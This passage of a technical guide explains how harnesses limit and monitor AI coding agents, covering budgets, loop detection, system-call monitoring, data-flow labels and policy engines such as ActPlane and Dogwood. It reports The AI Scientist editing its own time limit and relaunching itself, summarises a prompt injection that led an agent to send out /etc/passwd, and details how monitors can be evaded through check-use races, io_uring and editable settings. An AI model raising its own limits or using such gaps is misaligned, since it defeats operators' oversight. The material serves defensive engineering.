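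When a program runs out of gas, Ethereum reverses the program's changes but keeps the payment for the work. But when a shell command times out, anything it has already written or sent remains.

### Budgets for the task and the session

A time limit on each command doesn't limit the whole task. An agent that runs 100 commands of nine minutes each works for 15 hours without exceeding a ten-minute limit. A harness therefore needs nested budgets, in which every command counts towards its task's budget and every task counts towards its session's budget.

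*CodeScientist* (2025), a system that writes and runs its own research experiments, limited the time and cost of each experiment and of each round of running and debugging within it. A round could last up to 90 minutes and spend up to $1 on model calls, while the whole experiment could last up to six hours and cost up to $10. An experiment would therefore reach its time limit after four rounds if each took the full 90 minutes. If the rounds ran quickly but each spent the full $1, it would reach the cost limit after ten rounds, or sooner if there were other expenses.

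The limit for a new call should be

T = min(call limit, time left for the task, time left for the session) − grace period

If a call normally gets ten minutes but its task has only four left, the harness limits the call to 3 minutes and 50 seconds to leave a ten-second grace period. Otherwise the task would run past its deadline while the harness cleaned up the last command.

Time, tokens and money need separate counts because an agent can exhaust one while using little of the others. An overnight build takes hours but uses few tokens, while an agent that reads long documents may spend a lot of money in minutes. One way to keep the money budget exact is to reserve the maximum cost before each model call, as Chen and colleagues' gateway does.

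A step budget limits the number of turns an agent can take, where each turn is a reply from the model and the actions it requests. Claude Code has such a setting, `maxTurns`, for subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. A step budget is easy to understand and stops an agent that would otherwise keep going indefinitely. But turns vary greatly in how long they take, since one may read a short file and the next may run a test suite for ten minutes. Fifty turns with a ten-minute command in each could take more than eight hours.

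Subagents can also multiply a budget. If an agent with a two-hour budget starts ten subagents with two hours each, they can use 20 hours in total. To prevent this, subagents must draw on their parent's budget, much as child processes share their parent's cgroup.

### Repeated calls that finish on time

An agent can also get stuck repeating calls that each finish within their timeout. Suppose it keeps running a 20-second test that fails with the same message every time. No command times out, so the agent could run the test up to 180 times before a one-hour task budget stops it.

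Since ordinary debugging also repeats commands, a useful detector compares each call's command, output and fingerprint of the working files with those of the previous run. If the files have changed, the agent is probably testing a new idea. If all three are the same, the agent has probably learned nothing from the repeat.

The harness should remove timestamps, process IDs and other incidental details from the output before comparing it, or no two runs will match. It also needs an exception for waiting. An agent that checks every minute whether a remote build has finished will normally see the same answer many times, so a limit on total waiting time works better here than a limit on repeats.

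Some loops have more than one step. An agent might install version 1 of a library to fix one test, find that this breaks another, install version 2, and then return to version 1. The commands alternate and their outputs differ, but the working files keep returning to an earlier state. A detector that stores fingerprints of past states can catch this loop if the fingerprints include the installed packages.

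Repetition doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. A conventional program that returns to exactly the same state with the same inputs will repeat itself forever, but a language model's output can vary and its conversation grows with every attempt, so the next attempt may work. It therefore makes sense to tell the agent about the repetition first and stop it only if the loop continues. The overall budget is still necessary, because an agent that makes a trivial edit before each attempt will get past the detector.

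### Limits that the code can edit

All of these limits fail if the program can change them. The best-known example, from 2024, involves The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia to carry out machine-learning research by itself. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes how the system came up with an idea, used a coding assistant to edit an experiment template, ran the experiment and wrote a paper about it.

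Sakana AI reported that in one run the system edited the code to make a system call that ran the same script, so the script relaunched itself endlessly. In another, the experiments hit the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the edits and shows that the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

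The system's job was to edit experiment code, and *AI Finds A Way* reports that the relaunch command was inside the experiment script. Sakana AI's description of the system modifying "its own execution script" makes this sound more like an escape than it was. Many programmers would also raise a time limit after a timeout. The incident is weak evidence about the model's motives, but it clearly shows the danger of putting a limit in a file that an agent is supposed to edit.

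Sakana AI suggested sandboxing the system as a remedy. A sandbox helps only if the timer runs outside it, in a process that generated code can't alter or kill. The same applies to anything the timer depends on, including its settings and its record of when the task began. Relaunching a script gives the task unlimited time if each copy starts a fresh two-hour clock, but the supervisor can prevent this by starting one clock for the whole cgroup and stopping every copy at the same deadline.

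Claude Code lets the model choose a timeout for each command, which is safe as long as the model can't change the maximum. But the maximum can be set in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, which is among the files the agent is working on. A running session applies changes to that file once it is saved, except for features that read their values only at startup. An operator who wants a firm limit should set it in the managed settings, which an administrator deploys for the whole organisation and which override the project's values, and should make sure that the agent can't write to them.

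## How a monitor observes system calls

A monitor observes a program's system calls to record which files it opens and which machines it contacts. Resource limits and timers count what the program uses, but they don't record these actions. Linux offers several places to observe system calls, and the choice of place determines whether the monitor can refuse a call, how much it slows the program, and whether it records the same arguments that the kernel used.

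### One file-open request

Suppose an agent's Python script opens `/work/sales.csv`. Python keeps the path as a string in its own memory. It makes the system call `openat`, passing flags such as "read only" and a pointer, which is the memory address where the string begins. The kernel then works through these steps:

1. It enters its general system-call code, with the call's number and raw arguments in processor registers.
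2. It copies the path string from the script's memory into its own.
3. It resolves the path. It looks up each folder, follows any symbolic links (files that point to other paths) and arrives at a particular file.
4. It checks whether the process may open that file.
5. It returns an error or a file descriptor, a small number that the script will use for later reads.

The oldest technique, `ptrace`, works at step 1. It lets one process observe and control another and change its memory and registers, as the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes. Debuggers use it, and so does `strace`, a command that prints every system call a program makes. The kernel stops the script and switches to the tracer, which can read the path and cancel the call. The kernel stops the script again when the call ends so the tracer can read the result. This switching is slow, but Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026)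 note in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that `ptrace` is the only option where the operator has no access to the host, as in serverless containers.

A seccomp filter also runs at step 1, but inside the kernel. It receives the call's number and raw arguments and can't follow pointers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. The filter can therefore refuse every `openat`, or every one that requests write access, but it can't refuse one particular file, because it receives only the path's address. It can also log the call, kill the process, or pass the decision to a supervisor, a separate program that can read the path. Child processes inherit the filter.

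Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel where an eBPF program can run, including the entry and exit of system calls. At entry, the program can follow a pointer argument and copy the file path it points to. At exit, it can read the call's result, but it can't block the call at either point.

In *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026), eBPF programs block system calls by attaching to the functions that begin each call and injecting errors through a kernel facility. SysComb injects an error even when it also kills the process, because a process that receives a kill signal may still carry out part of its current call.

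Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework built for access-control systems such as SELinux. It places hooks throughout the kernel, and any module attached to a hook can refuse the operation. For a file-open request, the hook runs at step 4. eBPF programs have been able to attach to these hooks since Linux 5.7. One hook can serve several system calls, so the monitor can't always identify which call the program made. Houssel and colleagues cite earlier work that found some routes for moving data between processes had no hook in Linux 4.3, though kernel developers have since closed some of these gaps.

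gVisor replaces the kernel that the container uses. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls in its own code. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* explains that it can report every call to a process outside the sandbox. In *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022), the example is a compromised web server that tries to make a new file executable. The monitor raises an alert and can kill the container. *seccheck* (2025), the documentation of the underlying package, describes the reports as asynchronous, so the monitor may receive one after the call has finished.

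Rossi and colleagues timed `getpid`, a call that does almost nothing and takes 166 nanoseconds (ns) without monitoring:

| Technique | What it can read | Can it refuse the call? | Time for `getpid` | Privilege needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Arguments, path, result | Yes | About 12,000 ns | Usually the same user account |
| seccomp filter | Number and raw arguments | Yes | 217 ns | None, if the process first gives up gaining new privileges |
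| seccomp with a supervisor | Arguments and path | Yes | 5,167 ns | As above, plus access to the process's memory |
| eBPF tracepoint | Arguments, path, result | No | 297 ns | Root, to load the program |
| eBPF on an LSM hook | The file that the kernel found | Yes | Not in this test | Root, to load the program |
| gVisor | Call, full path, container | No, but the monitor can kill the container | Not in this test | Control over how the container starts |

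For a build that makes a million system calls, ptrace would add about 12 seconds and a tracepoint about 0.13 seconds. Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of LSM hooks on whole workloads instead. With the hook attached to a single container, processor time rose by 0.45% when the workload started many processes and by 7.89% when it wrote many files.

A tracepoint at system call entry records even calls that the kernel then refuses, so the monitor needs a second tracepoint at exit to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Houssel and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the work per event. Their LSM program avoided the extra work by running last among the attached modules, so it recorded only operations that all the others had allowed.

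### The gap between the check and the use

The path that a monitor reads at step 1 may differ from the one that the kernel copies at step 2. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this problem in Janus, a sandboxing tool that Garfinkel helped to build. Suppose the policy allows a program to read only `/tmp/foo`. One thread asks to open that file, and Janus reads the path and approves the call. Before the kernel copies the path, another thread that shares the memory changes it to a forbidden one. The kernel then opens the forbidden file.

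Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, explains which arguments are at risk. Direct arguments, such as numbers and flags, travel in registers or on the stack. The kernel copies them once, and the monitor reads the same copy. Indirect arguments, such as paths and network addresses, stay in the program's memory, where the monitor and the kernel read them separately, so the program can change them between the two reads. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) take at least one pointer to a program's memory. A seccomp filter can't follow pointers, so it avoids this race but can't enforce a rule about a particular path.

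The race also affects monitors that only record, so the log can show a different file from the one the program opened. Watson demonstrated both kinds of failure in real tools and found at least one such flaw in 16 of the 23 monitoring and control modules in one toolkit. Making the monitor faster didn't help. His attacks succeeded every time against both a tool that ran entirely in the kernel, where the gap lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, and one that consulted an outside process, where it lasted more than 100,000.

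Even if the path string stays the same, a symbolic link in it can point to a permitted file during the check and a forbidden one when the kernel opens it. Garfinkel recounts several failed attempts to fix this with rules about links. A rule against creating links to protected files did not cover links that already existed, and a rule against creating or renaming links did not cover renamed folders.

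Janus protected the string by copying it into kernel memory before the check and making the kernel use that copy, but a link could still change. An LSM hook on file opening avoids both problems because it runs after the kernel has copied the string and resolved the path. The hook receives the file the kernel is about to open, so changing the string or the link at that point doesn't substitute a different file.

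Watson favoured such integrated checks, although he noted that they don't remove every timing flaw. He also observed that an add-on that intercepts system calls can't coordinate with the kernel's own locks, so its resemblance to Anderson's reference monitor in a diagram is misleading.

A seccomp supervisor can avoid the race by opening the file itself and giving the script the resulting descriptor, so the kernel never uses the script's copy of the path. If the supervisor instead lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from the script's memory again and the race returns.

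### Tying events to a tool call

A machine may run many agents alongside its own services, so the monitor must work out which tool call caused each event. One method is to follow forks, in which one process creates another. The monitor gives the tool call's shell an identifier and copies it to every descendant process. SysComb tracks processes this way inside the kernel and removes each entry when the process exits. Linux reuses process numbers, so if an old entry remained, the monitor could attribute an unrelated process to the tool call.

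Containers complicate monitoring because each has its own namespaces, with separate process numbers and file paths. Process 12 in a container may be process 48,112 on the host, and `/work/sales.csv` may refer to different files in two containers. A monitor therefore needs to record the namespace with each process number or path.

Cgroups offer a simpler method. If the harness puts each command in its own cgroup, as AgentCgroup's wrapper does, every event can carry the group's identifier. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and traced only one. In the test that started many processes, attaching the LSM program directly to the traced container's cgroup added 0.45% in processor time, checking the cgroup inside the program added 0.85%, and recording everything and sorting it afterwards added 1.66%.

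### Reading a short trace

This invented trace is for a script named `report.py`. It omits the many calls that Python makes to load its libraries and set up an encrypted connection.

```
     time   call                                     result
 1   0.000  execve("/usr/bin/python3", "report.py")  0
 2   0.051  openat("/work/sales.csv", read)          3
 3   0.052  read(3, up to 65536 bytes)               18204
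 4   0.053  close(3)                                 0
 5   0.214  openat("/work/summary.txt", write)       3
 6   0.215  write(3, 96 bytes)                       96
 7   0.216  close(3)                                 0
 8   0.219  openat("/home/dev/.netrc", read)         permission denied
 9   0.220  socket(internet)                         3
10   0.221  connect(3, 203.0.113.7, port 443)        0
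11   0.260  write(3, 640 bytes)                      640
12   0.310  exit_group(0)
```

Line 1 shows Python starting with the script as its argument, and the result 0 means success. In line 2, the script opens the sales file and receives descriptor 3. It requests up to 65,536 bytes in line 3 and gets 18,204, then closes the file in line 4. The trace contains no calls for the next 161 milliseconds.

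In line 5, the script opens the summary file for writing and receives descriptor 3 again, because that number is free. Line 6 writes 96 bytes to the file, and line 7 closes it. Reads and writes identify a file only by its descriptor, so the monitor has to track which file each descriptor refers to. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a monitor for malicious AI models. ModelShield stores the path at each `openat` and looks it up at later reads and writes.

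A monitor's own records can easily become wrong. Janus once kept a list of each connection's type but overlooked a system call that makes a descriptor refer to something else, and nobody noticed for several years. Garfinkel's remedy was to get the information from the kernel when Janus needed it.

In line 8, the script tries to read `.netrc`, a file that often holds passwords, and the kernel refuses. Some Python networking libraries check that file automatically before they make a request, so the attempt may be harmless even though it looks suspicious. In lines 9 and 10, the script creates a network socket and connects to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. It sends 640 bytes in line 11 and exits with code 0 in line 12, which means it reported no error.

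### What system calls leave out

The trace doesn't show what the script did between lines 4 and 5. It might have averaged a column of figures or put customer names into a coded message, and neither would appear in the trace because neither needs a system call.

The meaning of the written bytes is also missing. A monitor could copy the 96 bytes in line 6, using extra time and storage, but it would still need to interpret them. Copying the 640 bytes in line 11 would reveal little because the script had already encrypted them.

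Some input and output happens without a separate system call for each operation. After a program maps a file into its memory, it can read and change the contents with ordinary processor instructions, so the trace shows the mapping but not each access.

io_uring is a larger gap. It lets a program place requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, which then opens files or sends data on the program's behalf. A system-call trace may show the program setting up the queue and submitting work, but no `openat` or `write`. LSM hooks still run when the kernel opens a file this way, because they sit on the path that opens the file. If an agent's programs don't need io_uring, a seccomp filter can refuse the call that sets it up.

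Events can also go missing when a monitor can't keep up or when someone tampers with it, which is a separate problem of coverage.

### Linking the trace to the model's request

The trace of `report.py` doesn't show why the script ran. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that records both the agent's system activity and its conversation with the model, without changing the agent.

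The agent encrypts its traffic to the model, so a recording from the network would be unreadable. AgentSight instead attaches eBPF probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, functions in the agent's encryption library. `SSL_write` receives each prompt just before encryption, and `SSL_read` returns each reply just after decryption. AgentSight copies the readable text at those points and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.

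Other probes record when processes start, open files and make connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from outside the agent's process tree. AgentSight then links the model's replies to the remaining events using several clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Text:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in a system call's arguments.

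If the model replies with `python3 report.py` and a child of the agent runs that command 200 milliseconds later, the process ancestry, timing and matching text all link the command to the reply. The attempt to open `.netrc` matches nothing in the reply, but ancestry still links it to the command. A separate language model then reads the combined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

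Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a staged prompt injection, an agent building a C project followed a link to a page with hidden instructions. The agent then read `/etc/passwd`, a list of user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the observing model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and the observing model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight traced six cooperating coding agents and showed that they delayed one another by competing for locked files.

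In these cases, the combined record explained events that neither half explained alone. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often the observing model would miss an attack or flag harmless work.

The measured slowdown is small. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later tested AgentSight on similar tasks:

| Task | Zheng and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
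| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9%, but the figures for single tasks are uncertain because an agent's running time varies with the model's replies, and Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times and Bao and colleagues five times. These times also don't measure the resources needed to run the observing model.

AgentSight is now a command-line tool. The documentation for version 0.2.25 of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* lists support for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Python agents and agents in Docker containers. The probes need root privileges, but the agent can run as an ordinary user. Some agents, including Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their program file, so AgentSight has to find the encryption functions there. It saves commands, exit codes, file changes, network destinations and model traffic in a local database. The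 documentation warns that this database can contain sensitive data because it includes prompts and replies.

AgentSight's links depend on the process tree and on timing. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules a script to run every hour. The system's scheduler, cron, starts the script long after the agent has exited, so the new process is outside both the agent's process tree and the time window.

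AgentLoupe tags each file the agent writes with an identifier for the model interaction that produced it. Any other process that opens or runs the file receives the identifier. In its developers' test, this traced a scheduled script back to the request that had created it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also traces causes through both processes and files, including renamed files.

AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues have tested its tracing on only two cases and haven't measured how often identifiers spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity.

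## Rules on single events, on order and on the flow of data

A monitor that records a trace also needs rules to judge it by. Suppose a team gives its coding agent these instructions:

- Never delete files under `/data`.
- Commit code only if the tests have passed since the last edit.
- Send nothing from the secrets file `/work/.env` over the network.

They look equally simple in English, but a monitor has to remember very different amounts to enforce them. In the notation of *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that enforces such rules inside the Linux kernel, they look roughly like this:

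```
source AGENT  = exec "claude"
source SECRET = file "/work/.env"

block unlink "/data/**"     if AGENT

kill exec "git" "commit"    if AGENT
     unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
     since write "**/*.js"

block connect "*"           if SECRET
```

`AGENT` and `SECRET` are labels that record where a process or its data came from. The `source` lines attach `AGENT` to any process that runs the program `claude` and `SECRET` to the secrets file.

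### What the monitor has to remember

When a process tries to delete a file, the monitor can apply the deletion rule using only the file's path and the process's label, without any record of earlier events.

The commit rule depends on order, but a single bit of memory is enough:

| Event | May the agent commit now? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `cart.js` | No |
| `npm test` exits with code 1 (failure) | No |
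| `npm test` exits with code 0 (success) | Yes |
| The agent edits `README.md` | Yes |
| The agent edits `cart.js` again | No |

Without the `since` line, one successful test run would permit every later commit. Even with that line, the rule is less strict than the English instruction. Editing a settings file doesn't reset the bit, even though the change can break the program. The monitor also checks only that the test command succeeded, so a test suite that checks nothing would satisfy the rule.

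The network rule needs much more memory because a secret can pass through several files and processes before it leaves the machine. The two-state automaton described earlier, which forbids sending after a read, works for one program. To follow a secret between programs, the monitor has to keep a set of labels for every process, file and connection.

### How a label spreads

Suppose a script puts the contents of the secrets file into a report, and another program compresses the report for upload:

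1. The script reads `/work/.env`, which carries `SECRET`. The monitor adds `SECRET` to the script's process.
2. The script writes `report.txt`, and the file receives the label.
3. A compression program reads `report.txt` and receives the label. So does the compressed file that it writes.
4. An upload program reads the compressed file and receives the label.
5. The upload program tries to connect to an outside server. The rule forbids connections by any process with `SECRET`, so the kernel refuses.

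The final step is the sink, the operation at which the rule applies. Labels also pass from a process to its children, and a process keeps its labels when it loads a new program. The uploader never accessed the secrets file, and neither its name nor its command line would have revealed the leak.

ActPlane stores a set of labels as a 64-bit number, with one bit for each label. If a process labelled `AGENT` (01) reads a file labelled `SECRET` (10), the monitor combines the bits and gets 11. Combining them takes a single processor instruction, but the 64-bit format limits a set to 64 different labels.

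Ordinary activity only adds labels. After a process has read a secret, the kernel can't determine whether the secret is still in the process's memory or which of its later writes contain it. Removing the label too early would let a leak through, so the monitor keeps it. A label therefore means secret data *may* have reached an object. If the monitor can't observe some route between processes, an unlabelled object may also contain secret data.

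ActPlane labels whole processes and files, which causes over-marking. For example, a test suite might read a database password from `.env` when it starts. Every log, coverage report and cache file it writes afterwards receives the `SECRET` label. If a package installer then reads the cache, it receives the label too and can no longer download packages, although the password was never in the cache. Some older systems track individual bytes or instructions, which is more precise but usually much slower.

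Agents make over-marking worse because the harness reads each command's output and sends it to the model, usually over the network. If the label follows that output, the network rule blocks the agent from reaching its model. The operator can exempt the model provider's address, but the harness still carries the label and passes it to every command it starts later, so those commands lose network access. If the label doesn't follow the output, the model can copy the secret into its next command, where it will be unlabelled.

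There must therefore be a safe way to remove labels. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can disable it and clear its labels. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a subprocess without the inherited labels. Child processes must still inherit labels that protect secrets, because otherwise a program could read the secrets and then start an unlabelled child process to send them.

### Following files after the agent has gone

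*Agent-Warden* uses a simpler version of the same idea to trace what an agent has influenced. It puts a single mark on the agent's process, which spreads to child processes, to files that marked processes write, and to processes that read those files. When a marked child exits, its parent is marked too, on the assumption that the parent used the child's results. This assumption may be wrong.

The test of *Agent-Warden* shows why the exit rule is useful. An agent's script wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. A monitoring script already running outside the agent's process tree then started `cat` to read the file. The mark survived the renaming because it was attached to the file itself, not its name. It passed to `cat`, then to the monitoring script when `cat` exited, and then to the monitoring script's log. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 120 runs, on two kinds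 of processor, and slowed a heavier test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%.

All the runs repeated one planned scenario, so they don't show how far the mark would spread on a busy machine. A backup program that read one marked file would mark its entire archive. Agent-Warden can't block anything, so over-marking would clutter an investigation without stopping anyone's work. It doesn't follow pipes, network connections or files mapped into memory, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts.

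### Which rules projects write

To find out which rules agents are given in practice, Zheng and colleagues examined 64 popular code repositories with instruction files for agents, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. A language model split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of these statements, 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent did:

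| What a monitor would have to examine | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or communication | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| File contents | 38% | Prefer one JavaScript keyword to another |
| One event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run all tests before committing |

The lower three rows add up to the 83% of policies that the study counts as visible to the system. That figure overstates what kernel monitors can enforce, because the largest group concerns the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. ActPlane can enforce the bottom two rows, or 607 policies (45%). Rules about several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories have at least one. The sample favoured recent projects about AI agents, so other software may have a different mix.

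Most of these policies also leave out information the monitor needs. "Run all tests" doesn't name the test command, and "without approval" depends on what the user has said. Only 26% of the policies visible to the system could become rules without information about the project or the task. Zheng and colleagues therefore have an agent write the rules, since it can read the repository. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies into rules that ActPlane accepted, at about three cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and such mistakes mattered in the tests.

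### Rules that an agent can add but not remove

An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, so ActPlane separates rules by when they were loaded. A privileged process installs the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The agent can add rules for itself and for the processes it starts.

Suppose the operator forbids deletions under `/data`, and the agent then starts a helper to update the documentation. The agent can add a rule that the helper may write only to `/work/docs`. Both rules bind the helper, which can add more but can't remove either. A check inside the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule, including indirect attempts such as creating a label that satisfies an exception in the operator's rule.

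If the agent is compromised, its own rules may be worthless, but the operator's rules remain in force. An operator's rule that is too broad will also block useful work until the operator fixes it.

Each rule also specifies an effect:

- **`block`** refuses the operation before it happens. The process continues and can try something else.
- **`kill`** ends the process just after the operation. It suits a compromised program that might otherwise try another route, but it comes too late to save a deleted file.
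- **`notify`** lets the operation go ahead and tells the agent about the rule. One project's rule reminds the agent to regenerate some code if it commits a change to the data format without doing so.

Blocking an operation before it runs relies on the LSM hooks described earlier, while killing can use tracepoints. In the 607 translated policies, 29% of the clauses block, 5% kill and 66% only notify, so most of the resulting rules would advise the agent without restraining it.

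An ordinary refusal reaches a program as an error such as "permission denied". The model may assume the file's permissions are wrong and waste time trying to change them. ActPlane's rules include a reason in plain language. When a rule fires, the kernel reports the rule's number, and a program outside the kernel looks up the reason and passes it to the harness. The model might then read that it must run `npm test` before committing.

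### How much the kernel and the explanation each add

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. A model wrote five short work sessions for each rule, 190 in total. Two of the five complied with the rule, though one was designed to look like a violation. The other three broke it in different ways: the agent made the forbidden tool call directly, put the action in a script and ran that, or triggered it through a file that looked harmless. The test agent then had up to five more steps to respond to the monitor.

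The comparison included three defences that check tool calls: a language model that approves or rejects each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls.

| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant sessions left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
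| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A monitor that never intervened would handle all 76 compliant sessions correctly and score 40%, only slightly less than the tool-level defences scored.

All the systems performed similarly when the agent made the forbidden call directly. ActPlane's advantage came from the script and hidden-file sessions. If the agent runs `python release.py` and that script commits the code, a tool-level defence can check only the Python command. ActPlane detects that the script has started `git commit` and applies the same rule as if the agent had run the command directly. It detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the tool-level defences.

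Two thirds of the violations were designed to use these indirect routes. The gap could be much smaller in ordinary work, where direct violations may be more common. But agents write and run scripts constantly, and a defence that misses nearly every hidden violation has a serious weakness, however rare such violations are.

The reported effect of explanations is larger still. With explanations, the agent complied after 86 of the 88 violations ActPlane detected (98%), compared with 27 of 86 (31%) when the same engine ran without them.

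The scoring accounts for some of this difference. A language model judged the outcomes. For indirect violations, its instructions counted a visible warning as a success if the warning identified the broken rule, even when the forbidden action had gone ahead. A silent refusal could count as a failure if the agent never understood what it had done wrong. The score therefore measures whether agents learn about rules and respond to them, but not how much harm ActPlane prevented. The sessions also simulated ordinary coding work, so they are weak evidence about an agent following an attacker's instructions.

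Qwen3.6-27B served as both the agent under test and the judge. People reviewed 50 random judgments, along with those the judge had flagged as uncertain, and agreed with all of them. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in both roles, the score was similar, at 77.4%.

Explanations also raised the number of false positives from 1 to 18. The engine probably matched many of the same harmless actions in both versions, but a notification can't disturb an agent that never sees it. In 17 of the 18 cases, the translating model had made a rule too broad. Rules that were too narrow caused misses. Zheng and colleagues showed the translator the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve, let it revise the rules once, and resolved 26 of them on a second attempt. They reran only those 28 sessions, so it isn't clear whether the revised rules would work on new violations or interfere with harmless work more often.

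Even a correctly translated rule can miss an equivalent action. A rule against starting `git commit` doesn't apply to a program that creates commits with its own code. The monitor would still observe that program's writes and connections, so a rule against writing to the repository's data or connecting to its server would be harder to evade. It would also be more likely to catch harmless work.

Enforcement added fairly little running time. With 32 rules loaded, a recorded agent session took 1.9% longer and a Linux kernel build took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends on a second attempt after a rule fires.

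In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that could lead an agent into unsafe actions. A model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of them (74%), but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The unsafe actions it missed included harmful messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a database or file-sharing service. The task descriptions often named the dangerous file or command, which made the rules easier to write, but they would not include an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page.

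### Remembering events without labels

A monitor can also enforce order by remembering what each process has done, without labelling files. BPFence, Galletta's system of typed policies, works this way. One of its policies targets an attacker who reads an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines), connects to port 22 on another machine, and then runs a command. Each action is common in legitimate work, so the monitor needs two flags:

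- `key_read` becomes true when the process reads an SSH key.
- `ssh_connected` becomes true when it connects to port 22, but only if `key_read` is already true.

When both flags are true, BPFence kills the process if it tries to start another program. Each flag adds about 19 nanoseconds to a checked operation. On a web server, a policy combining this rule with another reduced requests per second by 5.5%. Galletta points out that the popular monitor Falco judges each event on its own, and that Tetragon can block operations but can't base that decision on an earlier event.

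BPFence's compiler rejects policies that the kernel can't enforce, so a rule that a program must close a file within five seconds can only raise an alert. Galletta also proves that BPFence's monitors match the meaning of their policies, as long as every relevant event reaches them, whereas ActPlane has no comparable proof.

Per-process flags work poorly for agents, because each command an agent runs is usually a separate process. BPFence copies a process's flags to its children, but not to its parent or to processes that read its files. If one command copies the key to a file and the next command uses the copy, the second process lacks the first one's flags. The operator can instead keep one set of flags for a whole cgroup, so that all commands in the agent's container share them. This detects use of the copied key, but a command that reads a key for a good reason then restricts all the others.

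Galletta ran an attack and a harmless program against each of seven policies, and BPFence handled all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the policies work as written, but the test included too few harmless programs to estimate how often the policies would interrupt an agent's normal work.

Strands Box, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), records events at a higher level, in one history shared by the four monitored exits from an agent's sandbox: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for outside tools and a network gateway (Zorz, 2026). A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read a customer's file, whether a shell command or a Python script read it. The rule doesn't need to follow the data between processes, but it also blocks requests unrelated to the customer.

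Strands Box also returns a reason when it refuses an action. In AWS's example, an agent may post three messages to Slack in ten minutes, and a fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule. The agent can then wait instead of looking for a fault in its code.

An operator could easily create a gap in this design by accident. If the operator gives the agent direct access to a file, reads and writes of that file go through the operating system's sandbox and never enter the history, so a rule about what happens after the agent reads the file would never take effect. Zorz also quotes the AWS engineer Marc Brooker acknowledging that the interpreters and gateway add a lot of code that users have to trust. By Anderson's standard, this makes the mechanism harder to test completely.

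The rules are written in Dogwood, an AWS language that extends the older language Cedar. Cedar evaluates each request separately, while Dogwood can also check, count or add up earlier events. This is difficult when requests arrive at the same time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up completed transfers and all three requests arrive before any transfer finishes, the total is still zero and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and Dogwood refuses it.

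A rule that permits a sale only after somebody has approved it must wait for the response to the approval request, because the request may be denied. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for a hosted service that uses Dogwood, advises agents to wait for the earlier action to finish before starting one that depends on it.

In that service, each history covers only one session, and the caller chooses its identifier. The count towards a limit of three messages resets in a new session, so the harness should choose the identifier and keep the agent from changing it.

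Rules about earlier events also make policies harder to analyse. Cedar's tools can work out automatically what a set of policies permits, but InfoQ reports that they don't support Dogwood's rules about earlier events. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) says that Nvidia is adopting Cedar for its OpenShell sandbox partly because software can compare Cedar policies reliably, and partly as a step towards rules about history. Dogwood's example suggests that it will be hard to combine such rules with reliable comparison.

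## Running a command on trial before its effects become real

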